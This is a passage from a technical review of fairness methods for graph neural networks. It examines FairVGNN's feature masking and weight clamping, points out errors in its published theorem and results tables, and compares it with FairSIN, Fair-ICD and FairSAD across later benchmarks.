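### Theorem 2 and the gap between representations

Wang and colleagues justify the adaptive clamp with a second theorem, which puts an upper bound on the distance between the two groups' average representations. They assume that the encoder has one layer, which averages each person's features with those of their neighbours and multiplies the result by the weights $W$. They also assume that the graph's homophily $\chi$, the share of a neighbourhood (including the person at its centre) that belongs to that person's group, is the same for every neighbourhood.

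Suppose the features have averages $\mu_1$ in group 1 and $\mu_0$ in group 0. After propagation, the expected features of someone in each group are

$$\chi\mu_1 + (1-\chi)\mu_0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \chi\mu_0 + (1-\chi)\mu_1$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $(2\chi - 1)\Delta\mu$, where $\Delta\mu = \mu_1 - \mu_0$. At the homophily Wang and colleagues measured, propagation would preserve 61% of the original difference on German and 92% on Credit. Multiplying by the weights $W$ gives the difference between the average representations, $(2\chi-1)W\Delta\mu$.

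The clamp guarantees that no weight of feature $j$ exceeds $\epsilon p_j$ in absolute value. The feature can therefore add at most $\epsilon p_j |\Delta\mu_j|$ to the difference in any of the $d$ sums, which gives

$$\big\lVert (2\chi-1)\,W\Delta\mu \big\rVert_2 \;\le\; |2\chi-1|\;\epsilon\,\sqrt{d}\,\sum_j p_j\,|\Delta\mu_j|$$

Strong proxies have a large $|\Delta\mu_j|$, so lowering their keep probabilities reduces the bound more than lowering those of other features by the same amount.

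Suppose the three features in the earlier table differ between the groups by 1, −0.4 and 0.2, homophily is 0.8, and the encoder computes a single sum. The unclamped weights give a difference of 0.271 between the groups' averages. Clamping reduces it to 0.022, below the bound of 0.026.

The published theorem omits the absolute values and sums the signed terms $p_j \Delta\mu_j$. In the example, the negative difference then cancels most of the positive ones, and the bound comes to 0.0024, a ninth of the actual difference. The published bound is wrong whenever the groups' differences have mixed signs. It would also change if someone recoded a column from "employed" to "unemployed", which adds no information. Restoring the absolute values fixes the error, which doesn't undermine the reason for clamping.

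Wang and colleagues also infer from the theorem that lower homophily makes a model fairer, because neighbours from the other group smooth out the differences. This is true only down to a homophily of 0.5. Below that, each group's averages move past the midpoint towards the other group's original values, so the difference grows again with its sign reversed.

Strictly, the theorem covers none of the three encoders that Wang and colleagues tested. GCN weights neighbours differently depending on how many links they have, GIN adds neighbours' features instead of averaging them, and GraphSAGE has separate weights for a person's own features and the neighbours' average. The departure from the theorem probably matters most for GIN, since people with more neighbours can have larger sums. If one group has more links on average, that alone can separate the groups' representations.

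A more serious weakness is that the theorem bounds a difference in representations, while the parity gap depends on decisions. Wang and colleagues argue that very different representations lead to very different predictions, but similar average representations don't guarantee similar predictions, because predictions also depend on how much people vary within each group.

With the ten loan applicants, for example, linking each one to everyone of the same gender and nobody else makes homophily 1, so the bound is the same as without propagation. Yet propagation raised the parity gap from 40 points to 100, because it made everyone within a group identical.

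The theorem's assumptions imply that propagation usually has this effect. If people's features are independent, averaging over $n$ people divides the spread within each group by $\sqrt{n}$. People in the German graph have about 44 neighbours on average, according to Agarwal and colleagues, which would reduce the spread by a factor of 6.7. The difference between the groups falls only to 61% of its original size, so it becomes about four times as large relative to the spread. The real increase is probably smaller, because the edges join people with similar features and averaging similar values reduces the spread less.

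Later layers can also undo the clamp. If clamping reduces every number in the representation to a tenth of its former size, the final layer, which FairVGNN doesn't limit, can multiply its weights by ten and make exactly the same decisions. The scale didn't matter to Arjovsky and colleagues, because a different limit would only multiply their measured distance by a constant. In FairVGNN, however, a developer can make the fairness bound in Theorem 2 as small as they like by lowering $\epsilon$, without necessarily changing anyone's prediction.

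The final layer can't easily restore the balance between features within each sum. In the earlier example, the limits on the first and third features have a ratio of 1 to 19 whatever $\epsilon$ is. The relative limits therefore probably matter more than $\epsilon$, which mainly determines how many weights reach their limits. When $\epsilon$ is high, few weights do, so the relative limits have little effect. Once all the weights are at their limits, lowering $\epsilon$ further changes only the scale.

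A bound on predictions has to account for the final layer. *FairSplit* (2026) proves a bound on a smoothed version of the parity gap, with separate terms for the size of the final layer's weights and for the relation between the representation and the protected attribute. A developer can calculate the bound after training. Shrinking the representation while enlarging the final weights would not by itself reduce such a bound, because the two changes offset each other.

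### FairVGNN compared with the unmodified models

Wang and colleagues tested the full method on German, Credit and Bail with three types of encoder and averaged the results over five runs. The last column of the table shows how many points the parity gap narrowed for each point of AUC lost.

| Graph | Encoder | AUC, unmodified | AUC, FairVGNN | Parity gap, unmodified | Parity gap, FairVGNN | Reduction per AUC point |
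|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 74.11% | 72.41% | 35.17 | 1.71 | 20 |
| German | GIN | 72.71% | 71.65% | 13.56 | 0.43 | 12 |
| German | GraphSAGE | 75.74% | 73.84% | 24.30 | 1.36 | 12 |
| Credit | GCN | 73.87% | 71.34% | 12.86 | 5.02 | 3.1 |
| Credit | GIN | 74.36% | 71.36% | 14.48 | 2.85 | 3.9 |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 74.58% | 74.05% | 15.65 | 4.94 | 20 |
| Bail | GCN | 87.08% | 85.68% | 7.35 | 6.53 | 0.6 |
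| Bail | GIN | 86.14% | 83.22% | 8.55 | 5.67 | 1.0 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 90.71% | 91.56% | 2.16 | 1.14 | AUC rose |

On German, FairVGNN nearly closed the parity gap with every encoder and lost less than two points of AUC. The opportunity gap also almost disappeared, falling from 25.2 points to 0.9 with GCN. With GCN, the full method also clearly improved on a fixed mask over the four features most correlated with gender after propagation, as its parity gap was 6.6 points narrower at almost the same AUC.

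GCN's parity gap on Credit varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 5.22 points, which is larger than the average gap. Since a gap can't be negative, at least one of the five runs must have had a gap of more than nine points, not far below the unmodified model's 12.9. A developer who trained the model only once could easily see little improvement.

On Credit, GraphSAGE reduced the gap about as much as GIN did, but lost much less AUC. However, its loss of half a point is too small to give a reliable ratio of gap reduction to AUC loss, especially as the unmodified model's AUC had a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

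On Credit, accuracy and F1 rose while AUC fell. Accuracy rose by more than four points with every encoder, for example from 73.7% to 78.0% with GCN. The models ranked people slightly worse but classified more of them correctly, which could happen if they predicted the more common class for nearly everyone. Ye and colleagues observe that fairness methods on their own tend to raise the false positive rate on imbalanced data such as these.

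FairVGNN improved fairness far less on Bail. With GCN, the parity gap narrowed by 0.8 points, about as much as the gap varied between runs, and the opportunity gap stayed at 5.0. With GraphSAGE, the parity gap narrowed by a point, but the opportunity gap widened from 0.8 points to 1.7. The plain network that Qian and colleagues trained without edges had higher accuracy and a smaller parity gap than FairVGNN with GCN or GIN, and did about as well as FairVGNN with GraphSAGE.

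Wang and colleagues also compared FairVGNN with three other fairness methods, NIFTY, FairGNN and EDITS. FairGNN, Dai and Wang's adversarial method, also estimates the protected attribute for people who don't disclose it. EDITS prunes edges and adjusts features to bring the two groups' data closer together. On German with GCN, all three had parity gaps of 3.5 to 5.7 points and AUCs of 67% to 69%, so FairVGNN was fairer and better at ranking people. On Bail with GCN, NIFTY had a much smaller parity gap than FairVGNN, at 2.4 points, but its AUC was only 78.2%.

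The claim that FairVGNN has the best trade-off is based mainly on average ranks. For each encoder, it had the best average rank over AUC, F1, accuracy and the two gaps on all three graphs. An average of ranks ignores the size of the differences. It also counts accuracy and F1 separately although they tend to move together, so FairVGNN's large gains in both on Credit help it twice. The table of results is better evidence. It shows a large fairness gain on German, a moderate but unstable one on Credit, and a small one on Bail.

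### How much each part contributed

Wang and colleagues trained versions of FairVGNN without the masks, without the clamp and without either, to separate the effects of masks, clamping and adversarial training. The table shows the parity gaps.

| Graph | Encoder | Unmodified | No masks or clamp | Masks only | Clamp only | Masks and clamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 35.17 | 7.74 | 3.19 | 5.56 | 0.77 |
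| German | GIN | 13.56 | 5.70 | 3.44 | 2.76 | 0.43 |
| German | GraphSAGE | 24.30 | 6.18 | 2.80 | 3.67 | 1.36 |
| Credit | GCN | 12.86 | 11.91 | 9.05 | 6.94 | 5.02 |
| Credit | GIN | 14.48 | 6.66 | 3.16 | 3.36 | 2.85 |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 15.65 | 7.27 | 5.09 | 7.23 | 4.94 |
| Bail | GCN | 7.35 | 8.32 | 6.61 | 7.24 | 6.53 |
| Bail | GIN | 8.55 | 7.48 | 5.24 | 6.80 | 5.67 |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 2.16 | 3.51 | 2.99 | 1.51 | 1.14 |

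On German with GCN, FairVGNN without masks or clamping cut the gap from 35.2 points to 7.7, about four fifths of the full method's reduction. Its AUC was 75.0%, slightly higher than the unmodified model's 74.1%. Adversarial training of the encoder therefore seems to account for most of the reduction, without lowering AUC. Some of the improvement may instead come from FairVGNN's different training schedule. The comparison can't rule this out because it has no version that keeps the schedule and removes the discriminator.

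Adversarial training contributed less on the other graphs. On Credit with GCN, the model without masking or clamping still had a gap of 11.9 points, so masking and clamping produced most of the reduction. On Bail, adversarial training alone widened the gap with two of the three encoders.

Averages over all nine rows even out some of this variation:

| Version | Average AUC | Average parity gap |
|---|---|---|
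| Unmodified | 78.8% | 14.9 |
| No masks or clamp | 78.6% | 7.2 |
| Masks only | 77.6% | 4.6 |
| Clamp only | 78.1% | 5.0 |
| Masks and clamp | 77.3% | 3.2 |

Compared with adversarial training alone, adding the clamp narrowed the average gap by 2.2 points and lowered AUC by 0.5, or about 4 points of gap per point of AUC. Adding masks narrowed it by 2.6 points and lowered AUC by 1.0, or about 2.6 points of gap per point of AUC. The clamp may therefore lower AUC less for the same reduction in the gap, though the difference is small compared with the variation between runs. Much of the average effect of adversarial training comes from German. On Credit and Bail, adversarial training produced a little under half of the total reduction.

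Wang and colleagues conclude that masks and clamping reduce bias in different ways and that their effects add up. The version with both has the smallest average gap, which supports this. They also report that removing the masks usually does more harm than removing the clamp, as it did for the parity gap in six of the nine rows. But without masks there are no keep probabilities, so the version without them gave every feature the same limit, $\epsilon$. This made the clamp looser and less selective, so the test can't separate the effect of removing the masks from the effect of weakening the clamp.

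The clamp does not always help. On Bail with GIN, removing it raised AUC from 83.2% to 85.1% and accuracy from 83.9% to 85.9%, while the parity gap narrowed from 5.7 points to 5.2 and the opportunity gap from 5.8 to 4.3. The standard deviations are large enough that the clamp may have made no real difference to fairness here, but nothing in these results suggests it was worth using. Its clearest benefit was on Bail with GraphSAGE, where it reduced the parity gap from 3.0 points to 1.1 and lowered AUC by only half a point.

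### Adaptive clamping, plain clamping and spectral normalisation

To test whether one limit for all features would work as well as a separate limit for each, Wang and colleagues replaced adaptive clamping with plain clamping, which limits every weight to $\epsilon$, and with spectral normalisation. They kept the rest of FairVGNN. Each cell shows the parity gap, with AUC in brackets.

| Graph | Encoder | Adaptive clamping | Plain clamping | Spectral normalisation |
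|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 1.71 (72.4%) | 4.54 (73.3%) | 3.94 (71.2%) |
| German | GIN | 0.43 (71.7%) | 1.82 (71.6%) | 7.73 (71.3%) |
| German | GraphSAGE | 1.36 (73.8%) | 4.85 (72.4%) | 3.74 (73.0%) |
| Credit | GCN | 5.02 (71.3%) | 4.67 (69.6%) | 5.67 (70.2%) |
| Credit | GIN | 5.09 (74.1%) | 7.03 (73.2%) | 2.60 (71.1%) |
| Credit | GraphSAGE | 4.94 (74.1%) | 7.03 (73.2%) | 5.27 (73.9%) |
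| Bail | GCN | 6.53 (85.7%) | 6.86 (86.0%) | 7.53 (86.1%) |
| Bail | GIN | 5.67 (83.2%) | 7.73 (84.7%) | 7.07 (85.5%) |
| Bail | GraphSAGE | 1.14 (91.6%) | 3.45 (91.5%) | 2.55 (93.4%) |

Adaptive clamping had the smallest parity gap in seven of the nine rows. Both exceptions were on Credit, where plain clamping was slightly fairer with GCN, and spectral normalisation was much fairer with GIN. Chance is a better explanation for the GCN result than Wang and colleagues' suggestion that plain clamping removed more information of every kind, including information useful for the prediction. The gaps differed by only 0.35 points, with standard deviations of 4 to 5 points. Both versions also used the same $\epsilon$, and a keep probability can't exceed 1, so the plain limits were never tighter than the adaptive ones.

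The GIN exception probably results from a mistake in the table. The row lists an AUC of 74.05% and a parity gap of 5.09 points for adaptive clamping, while the main results for the same model are 71.36% and 2.85 points. The row's figures match those reported elsewhere for a GraphSAGE model with masks and no clamp, including the standard deviations. If the main results are used instead, spectral normalisation's parity gap of 2.60 points is only slightly smaller than adaptive clamping's, and the AUCs are about the same. Spectral normalisation still has the smaller opportunity gap, at 0.9 points compared with 1.7.

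The plain-clamping results on Credit are also suspicious because they are identical for GIN and GraphSAGE on all five measures. Two different encoders would be very unlikely to produce this, so at least one row must be wrong. A shorter version of the comparison labels its Credit results as GIN but uses GraphSAGE's main results for adaptive clamping and GIN's for spectral normalisation, so it compares two encoders as well as two ways of limiting weights.

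The full method on the German dataset with GCN has a parity gap of 1.71 points in the main results but 0.77 in the test of its parts. The variation between runs that Wang and colleagues warn about could explain this smaller discrepancy, but it can't explain identical figures for different models.

The six rows for German and Bail have no such obvious errors. Across them, the parity gap averaged 2.8 points with adaptive clamping, 4.9 with plain clamping and 5.4 with spectral normalisation. Average AUC was almost equal, at 79.7%, 79.9% and 80.1%. This is fairly good evidence that adaptive clamping was the fairest of the three versions as tested. On Bail, however, spectral normalisation had a higher AUC than adaptive clamping with every encoder. With GraphSAGE, adaptive clamping had a parity gap 1.4 points narrower than spectral normalisation and an AUC 1.8 points lower.

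It is less certain that treating features differently is what made adaptive clamping fairer. Wang and colleagues chose $\epsilon$ for the adaptive version and reused it for plain clamping. If the average keep probability is 0.5, the adaptive limits are on average half as high as the plain ones. Wang and colleagues also found that raising $\epsilon$ made predictions less fair, so plain clamping might have done better with a lower value. Distinguishing the benefit of adapting the limits from that of tightening them would require tuning $\epsilon$ separately for plain clamping.

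## How masking fared in later comparisons

All the FairVGNN results so far in this report come from its developers. Other researchers have since retrained it alongside competing methods. They agree that it nearly closes the parity gap on German but narrows it much less on Bail. On the two Pokec graphs, where the edges are real friendships, their results range from a large gain in fairness to a small loss.

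### Ten methods on seven graphs

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison in *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*. They trained ten fairness methods on seven graphs using each method's published code, searched for good settings, and averaged three runs. Two of the researchers had also worked on FairVGNN, so the test is not fully independent. The table compares FairVGNN with the unmodified GCN.

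| Graph | AUC, unmodified | AUC, FairVGNN | Parity gap, unmodified | Parity gap, FairVGNN | Opportunity gap, unmodified | Opportunity gap, FairVGNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | 64.2% | 71.2% | 10.4 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 2.4 |
| Pokec-n | 67.1% | 70.1% | 14.7 | 5.3 | 17.2 | 7.6 |
| German | 67.4% | 65.5% | 32.4 | 3.1 | 23.4 | 1.8 |
| Credit | 62.6% | 68.8% | 20.6 | 9.9 | 19.2 | 7.3 |
| Bail | 84.6% | 84.7% | 8.5 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 5.6 |

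Masking narrowed both gaps on all five graphs. Taken at face value, the results also show little or no loss in accuracy. AUC rose by three to seven points on three graphs, hardly moved on Bail, and fell by 1.9 points on German, which is less than the variation between runs.

FairVGNN also had the highest AUC of all the methods on both Pokec graphs and on Credit, but it was not the fairest. NIFTY had parity gaps of about 2.5 points on the Pokec graphs, but its AUC was 8.6 points lower than FairVGNN's on Pokec-z and 3.4 points lower on Pokec-n. FairWalk and CrossWalk, which build representations from random walks along the edges and ignore people's features, had gaps below two points on the Pokec graphs but also predicted worse than FairVGNN. Dong and colleagues recommend FairVGNN and three other methods to developers who want to balance utility and group fairness.

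They also measured how much utility differs between the groups, and the difference was larger with FairVGNN than with the unmodified model on four of the five graphs. On German, it rose from 2.9 points to 17.1. A model that approved everyone on German would be right about 72% of men and 65% of women, which are the groups' base rates. If utility here means accuracy, approving nearly everyone would explain less than half of the difference. The rest could be noise on such a small graph, or the model may have become much better at judging one sex than the other while approving both at similar rates.

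The other two graphs link researchers who have written papers together, and FairVGNN ran out of memory on both. The smaller has 39,424 people, fewer than either Pokec graph, but 5,694 features per person. FairVGNN probably ran out of memory because of the number of features, since it makes ten masked copies of the features in each round.

### A weak unmodified model

A fairness method looks better if the unmodified model it is compared with is poorly trained. Two teams with rival methods have also retrained FairVGNN with GCN on the Pokec graphs. Their papers are *FairSIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) and *Fair Graph Representation Learning via Sensitive Attribute Disentanglement*, which introduces FairSAD.

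| Graph | Test | Parity gap, unmodified | Parity gap, FairVGNN | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pokec-z | benchmark | 10.4 | 6.3 | AUC +7.0 |
| Pokec-z | FairSIN | 4.0 | 1.8 | accuracy −5.1 |
| Pokec-z | FairSAD | 3.9 | 3.3 | AUC −0.9 |
| Pokec-n | benchmark | 14.7 | 5.3 | AUC +3.1 |
| Pokec-n | FairSIN | 3.8 | 1.7 | accuracy −2.5 |
| Pokec-n | FairSAD | 2.8 | 4.4 | AUC −1.2 |

The benchmark's unmodified GCN was far less fair than the other two, and less fair than the GCN that Qian and colleagues trained, which had gaps of 4.8 points on Pokec-z and 7.8 on Pokec-n. It also had a lower AUC on Pokec-z, 64.2%, compared with 74.9% for Qian and colleagues' GCN and 76.4% for the FairSAD team's. Even FairVGNN, at 71.2% in the benchmark, scored below those two unmodified GCNs. On Credit, the benchmark's GCN had an AUC of 62.6%, while other teams' GCNs had 67.6% to 73.9%. So the gains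 in AUC, and part of the gains in fairness, probably reflect a weak starting point.

The AUC figures for the Pokec graphs look odd for another reason. The two labels are about equally common there, and other teams' AUCs are several points higher than their accuracies, but the benchmark's GCN has a lower AUC (64.2%) than accuracy (66.0%) on Pokec-z. The benchmark's code may have calculated AUC from yes-or-no predictions instead of scores, which discards most of the ranking. FairVGNN's AUC is 3.7 points above its accuracy, so its code may have used scores. Accuracy doesn't depend on this choice, and FairVGNN's accuracy rose by 1.5 points on Pokec-z, well within the variation between runs, and didn't rise on Pokec-n.

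On German, the benchmark's unmodified GCN had a parity gap of 32 points, close to the 35 to 37 points that most other teams report. FairVGNN reduced the gap to 3.1 points in the benchmark and to 1.4 in the FairSAD tests, both close to the original result of 1.7. This large reduction is therefore the most reliable result in favour of the method.

### Compared with a network that ignores the edges

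Most of that reduction can be achieved without any fairness method. The plain network that Qian and colleagues trained without edges had a parity gap of 7.3 points on German. FairVGNN's gaps there are smaller, but the plain network's gap had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so the advantage is uncertain.

On Bail, the plain network had an AUC of 90.7%, compared with 88.8% for GCN, and a parity gap of only 0.8 points. FairVGNN with GCN did much worse on both measures in every comparison, with a gap of 6.3 to 6.5 points and an AUC of 84.7% in the benchmark and 87.1% in the FairSAD tests. On Credit, the plain network had an AUC of 71.4% and a gap of 2.3 points. FairVGNN roughly matched it in the FairSAD tests (AUC 71.3%, gap 3.5 points) but not in the benchmark (AUC 68.8%, gap 9.9 points). These teams split the data and chose their models differently, so small differences between their figures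 mean little, but the difference on Bail is too large to dismiss for that reason.

A test of whether a method can use the edges without absorbing their bias needs graphs whose edges help prediction. Qian and colleagues made such graphs by editing the old ones. In Credit, they deleted 30,000 edges between people who were in the same age group but had different labels. GCN's AUC rose from 67.6% to 91.5%, and its parity gap rose from 11.5 points to 16.9. In German and Bail, they also added edges between people with the same label. These edits make the edges informative by using the labels to choose them, presumably including the labels of people in the test set, so the resulting accuracies are weak evidence about real applications.

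Their two new Twitter graphs are more natural. One contains 3,508 basketball and baseball players, and the task is to predict each player's sport, with race as the protected attribute. GCN, which uses the graph's edges, was 95.2% accurate with a parity gap of 81 points, while the plain network, which doesn't use them, was 66.9% accurate with a gap of 30 points. Race and sport are so closely related among these players that even a perfect predictor would have a gap of more than 85 points, so no method could close the gap without losing a great deal of accuracy.

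The other Twitter graph, with 6,951 people in computer science or psychology and gender as the protected attribute, leaves more room to reduce the parity gap. FairGNN, which trains against a discriminator but has no mask, reduced the gap there from 25.2 points to 22.8 and lowered accuracy from 81.7% to 80.9%. Qian and colleagues did not test FairVGNN on any of these graphs, so Pokec is still the best evidence on how masking performs when edges matter.

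### Choosing the final model

Some of the disagreement between the comparisons may come from how each team picked the version of the model to report. In the example told earlier, three selection rules gave NIFTY parity gaps between 2.6 and 8.2 points on German. Qian and colleagues repeated the exercise on more graphs:

| Graph | Rule | Accuracy | AUC | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | fairest above preset thresholds | 70.0% | 65.5% | 1.7 |
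| German | lowest error on held-out data | 71.2% | 67.9% | 1.1 |
| German | highest AUC on held-out data | 65.6% | 68.5% | 6.9 |
| Bail | fairest above preset thresholds | 81.1% | 81.3% | 4.9 |
| Bail | lowest error on held-out data | 80.1% | 79.7% | 4.8 |
| Bail | highest AUC on held-out data | 70.3% | 83.4% | 2.1 |
| Credit | fairest above preset thresholds | 68.5% | 69.2% | 10.1 |
| Credit | lowest error on held-out data | 74.2% | 69.2% | 8.8 |
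| Credit | highest AUC on held-out data | 60.4% | 69.3% | 13.3 |

On Credit, the highest-AUC rule gave accuracy 14 points lower than the lowest-error rule, although AUC was almost the same. Choosing a stage of training by AUC alone can therefore leave the cutoff badly placed. Depending on the direction of the error, a badly placed cutoff can make the parity gap look much better, as on Bail, or much worse, as on Credit.

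The German rows also show how noisy these results are. With the same method on the same graph, the lowest-error rule gave the largest gap in the earlier example (8.2 points) but the smallest here (1.1). So we can't use the earlier example to determine which rule favours fairness on German, and part of the difference between the rules in that example may be chance.

An extreme case occurred on a graph of 403 basketball players, where the task is to predict whether a player earns more than the median. Under the highest-AUC rule, FairGNN had an AUC of 79.8%, the best of any rule, and both fairness gaps were exactly zero. But its F1 was zero, because it predicted a low salary for everyone. Anyone comparing models only on AUC and the two gaps would have ranked this one first.

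The common rule that Qian and colleagues propose prevents such cases by also requiring a good F1. It starts with a limit of 5% below the best scores and loosens it in steps to 10%. As they write it, however, a later step replaces the earlier choice whenever it finds a fairer stage, so the final choice is the fairest stage within 10% and the stricter limits have no effect. If the best accuracy is 70%, the rule can accept 63%. This is a large allowance, since the accuracy losses at issue in this literature are often one or two points.

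Dong and colleagues chose the settings with the lowest error on held-out data, a criterion that does not include fairness. This may partly explain why FairVGNN had larger gaps on the Pokec graphs in the benchmark than in the other two comparisons.

### Adding information from the other group

The main objection to masking, as to deleting columns, is that it also removes information useful for the prediction. Yang and colleagues make this argument against both masking features and deleting edges. Their method, FairSIN, leaves the features in place and adds something that offsets the bias.

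What it adds is the average features of a person's neighbours in the other group. In the invented example of ten loan applicants, the men average 6.8 years of employment and the women 4.2. Suppose every man has female neighbours with the women's average, and every woman has male neighbours with the men's average. FairSIN adds δ times the neighbours' value to each person's own:

| δ | Men's average | Women's average | Difference |
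|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 15.2 | 17.8 | −2.6 |

The group averages are equal at δ = 1, and above that the difference between them has the opposite sign. People keep their order within each group, which preserves the evidence about repayment.

The simplest version, FairSIN-G, does this by giving extra weight to edges between the groups. But many people have no such edges. On Pokec-n, people have 16.5 neighbours on average, of whom only 0.7 live in the other region, and 69% of people have none there at all. FairSIN-F therefore trains a small network to predict the other-group average from a person's own features:

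$$\tilde{x}_i = x_i + \delta\,\text{MLP}(x_i)$$

FairSIN trains the network on people who have neighbours in the other group, then applies it to everyone. The full method repeats this step in every layer and adds a discriminator, much as FairVGNN does.

Yang and colleagues say that the added features also supply extra useful information. Real neighbours' features can do this, but the predicted average depends only on the person's own features, so it can't contain any new facts about that person. It may still help by passing on patterns that the small network learned from the rest of the graph. Because the average adds no new facts about the person, the step doesn't necessarily remove information about the protected attribute either. It equalises averages, like the linear decorrelation described earlier, and a flexible model may still tell the groups apart. The proof that the attribute becomes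 harder to infer assumes a linear predictor.

In their experiments, FairSIN had higher accuracy and a smaller parity gap than the unmodified model in all nine combinations of three graphs (Bail and the two Pokec graphs) and three encoders. These are the averages:

| Version | Average accuracy | Average parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 73.9% | 4.1 |
| FairVGNN | 72.6% | 2.8 |
| FairSIN, discriminator only | 73.8% | 3.2 |
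| FairSIN, added features only | 74.4% | 2.8 |
| FairSIN, both | 74.8% | 1.8 |

FairVGNN narrowed the gap by about 1 point for each point of accuracy lost. Adding features without a discriminator narrowed it by the same amount and slightly raised accuracy. A discriminator alone came close to FairVGNN's gap with almost no loss of accuracy.

This supports the objection, but less strongly than the averages suggest, because nearly all of FairVGNN's loss occurred with one encoder. With GCN, it lost 3.5 points of accuracy on average and narrowed the gap by 1.5. With GIN and GraphSAGE, it lost only 0.2 points and narrowed the gap by 1.1. If the masks discarded a lot of useful information, we would expect substantial losses with every encoder. The largest loss, 5.1 points with GCN on Pokec-z, also had a standard deviation of 4.7, so one or two failed runs may account for much of it. In FairVGNN's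 original tests, adding masks lowered AUC by about one point on average, which is probably a better estimate of what the masks themselves discard.

Yang and colleagues also tuned δ over a wide range for their own method. They found that FairSIN is more accurate than the unmodified model, which suggests that the added features or the extra tuning improve prediction for reasons unrelated to fairness. A more even test of masking would give FairVGNN's encoder the same advantage.

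### Substituting neighbours

Wo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness in Graph Neural Networks via Counterfactual Debiasing*, make the same objection to masking and propose Fair-ICD. It keeps every edge between the groups and replaces each neighbour from a person's own group with the most similar person it can find in the other group. On Pokec-n, this raises the average number of other-region neighbours from 0.7 to 8.1 and reduces the number of people with none from 46,134 to 8,183. A small network then learns to predict the average features of a person's new neighbours from the person's own features. Fair-ICD adds this prediction to the person's features, as FairSIN does, and trains the encoder against a discriminator.

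To show that masking loses information, Wo and colleagues compare three strategies on Pokec-n with GCN:

| Strategy | Accuracy | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.55% | 3.75 |
| Deleting edges | 67.24% | 1.22 |
| Masking features | 66.10% | 1.69 |
| Substituting neighbours | 69.06% | 0.67 |

Masking lost 2.45 points of accuracy and narrowed the gap by 2.06, or about 0.8 points for each point of accuracy lost. But the row for masking is FairVGNN's result, which also reflects adversarial training and weight clamping, and the row for deleting edges is NIFTY's, which also alters features. The table therefore compares complete methods and doesn't isolate the effect of masking. These figures also use GCN, the least favourable encoder for FairVGNN here. With GIN, FairVGNN lost 0.9 points of accuracy and narrowed the gap by 1.8, and with GraphSAGE it lost 0.5 and narrowed the gap by 2.0.

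Only the Fair-ICD results in this comparison are new. The figures for the unmodified models and the rival methods, including the standard deviations, are identical to those of Yang and colleagues, so this is not a second test of FairVGNN. Wo and colleagues do not compare their method with FairSIN, but on the same graph FairSIN had a slightly smaller parity gap than Fair-ICD with all three encoders, and the two methods' accuracies were within 0.3 points of each other. With GraphSAGE, FairVGNN also had a smaller gap than Fair-ICD, at 1.1 points compared with 1.2.

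Substitution replaces many real friendships with links to strangers who have similar features, a drawback that these results don't measure. The edges of German, Credit and Bail were uninformative because they were similarity links too. Fair-ICD limits the damage by running the encoder on the original graph and using the altered one only to train the small network. The method was tested only on Pokec-n, so it is hard to know whether it would work on a graph where friendships matter more for the prediction.

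### Separating the attribute before masking

FairSAD sorts the representation into components before it applies a mask. It starts with the edges, using a small network that takes the features of two linked people and divides the weight of their edge among four channels. Ideally, a friendship that exists because two people live in the same region falls mostly into one channel, and a friendship between colleagues into another. Each channel then runs its own propagation and produces four of the 16 numbers in the representation.

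Two penalties keep the channels distinct. One increases with the distance correlation between channels, a measure that also detects nonlinear relations. The other is lower when a classifier can identify which channel a set of numbers came from.

The theoretical case for this depends on the false lemma that if the channels are independent of each other, at most one can be related to the protected attribute. Suppose someone tosses two fair coins for each person and puts the person in group 1 only if both land heads. The coins are independent, but both are related to the group, since each lands heads for everyone in group 1 and for only a third of group 0. Information about the attribute can therefore remain spread over several channels even when the separation works perfectly, so experiments are needed to determine whether the method helps.

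The FairSAD team compared it with FairVGNN and an unmodified GCN over five runs:

| Graph | AUC, GCN | AUC, FairVGNN | AUC, FairSAD | Parity gap, GCN | Parity gap, FairVGNN | Parity gap, FairSAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 65.9% | 72.4% | 70.4% | 36.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Bail | 87.1% | 87.1% | 88.5% | 9.2 | 6.3 | 3.0 |
| Credit | 70.7% | 71.3% | 72.1% | 10.2 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Pokec-z | 76.4% | 75.5% | 76.3% | 3.9 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
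| Pokec-n | 73.9% | 72.7% | 73.7% | 2.8 | 4.4 | 1.9 |

FairSAD had the smallest gap on every graph and never lost more than 0.1 points of AUC. But its F1 on Pokec-n fell by 2.2 points, and its near-zero gap on German came with an F1 of 82.3%, almost exactly what approving everyone would give. FairVGNN also lost little AUC, at most 1.2 points, but it made predictions on Pokec-n less fair, widening the parity gap by 1.6 points and the opportunity gap by 3.1.

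FairSAD has its own encoder, so the comparison with GCN doesn't show what the mask contributed. A test with parts of the method removed is more informative:

| Graph | Parity gap, separation only | Parity gap, mask only | Parity gap, both | AUC, separation only | AUC, mask only | AUC, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 6.5 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 68.8% | 70.5% | 72.1% |
| Pokec-z | 4.2 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 75.8% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
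| Pokec-n | 2.5 | 5.8 | 1.9 | 73.0% | 71.9% | 73.7% |

Adding the mask to the separated representation narrowed the gap and raised AUC on all three graphs, while F1 fell by less than a point on the Pokec graphs. This is the best evidence that a mask need not reduce utility much if the attribute is already fairly well isolated in the representation. Without separation, the mask did well on Credit and Pokec-z but left a gap of 5.8 points on Pokec-n, where FairVGNN's mask also failed. This is probably because useful and biased information are more closely mixed in Pokec-n's features, but the standard deviations are too large for two failures on one graph to prove it.

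### When few people disclose the attribute

FairVGNN's discriminator is trained on people's actual group membership, and FairSIN and Fair-ICD need it to identify neighbours from the other group. Many people don't disclose it. FairGLite, described earlier, still uses a learned mask in this situation, but researchers have moved away from masks in newer methods.

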